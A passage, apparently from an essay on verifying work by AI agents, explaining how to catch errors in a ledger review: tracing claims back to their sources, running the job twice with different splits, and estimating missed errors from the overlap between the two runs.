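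The checker should also trace some claims back to their sources and read beyond the quoted words. Some judges would have seen that a quote was misleading if they had read a few more lines of the film review. The checker can catch omissions by tracing in the other direction, from a line in the bank statement up to the final report. A checker who starts from the report won't find a refund that an agent left out.

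Finally, the company can do the job twice with different splits. If one group of agents divides the ledger by month and another by supplier, the March payment and its September refund go to different agents in the first group but to the same agent in the second. Where the two results disagree, at least one is wrong.

The overlap between the two groups also gives an estimate of how many errors both have missed. Suppose the monthly agents find 40 errors, the supplier agents find 30, and 20 of these are the same. The monthly agents have found two-thirds of the errors that the supplier agents found. If they also found two-thirds of all errors, there are 60 in total. Together the groups have found 50 different errors, so about ten remain. This works only if the two groups miss errors independently. If both use the same model and it always misreads payments in foreign currencies, those errors won't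 appear in either list, and the estimate will be too low.
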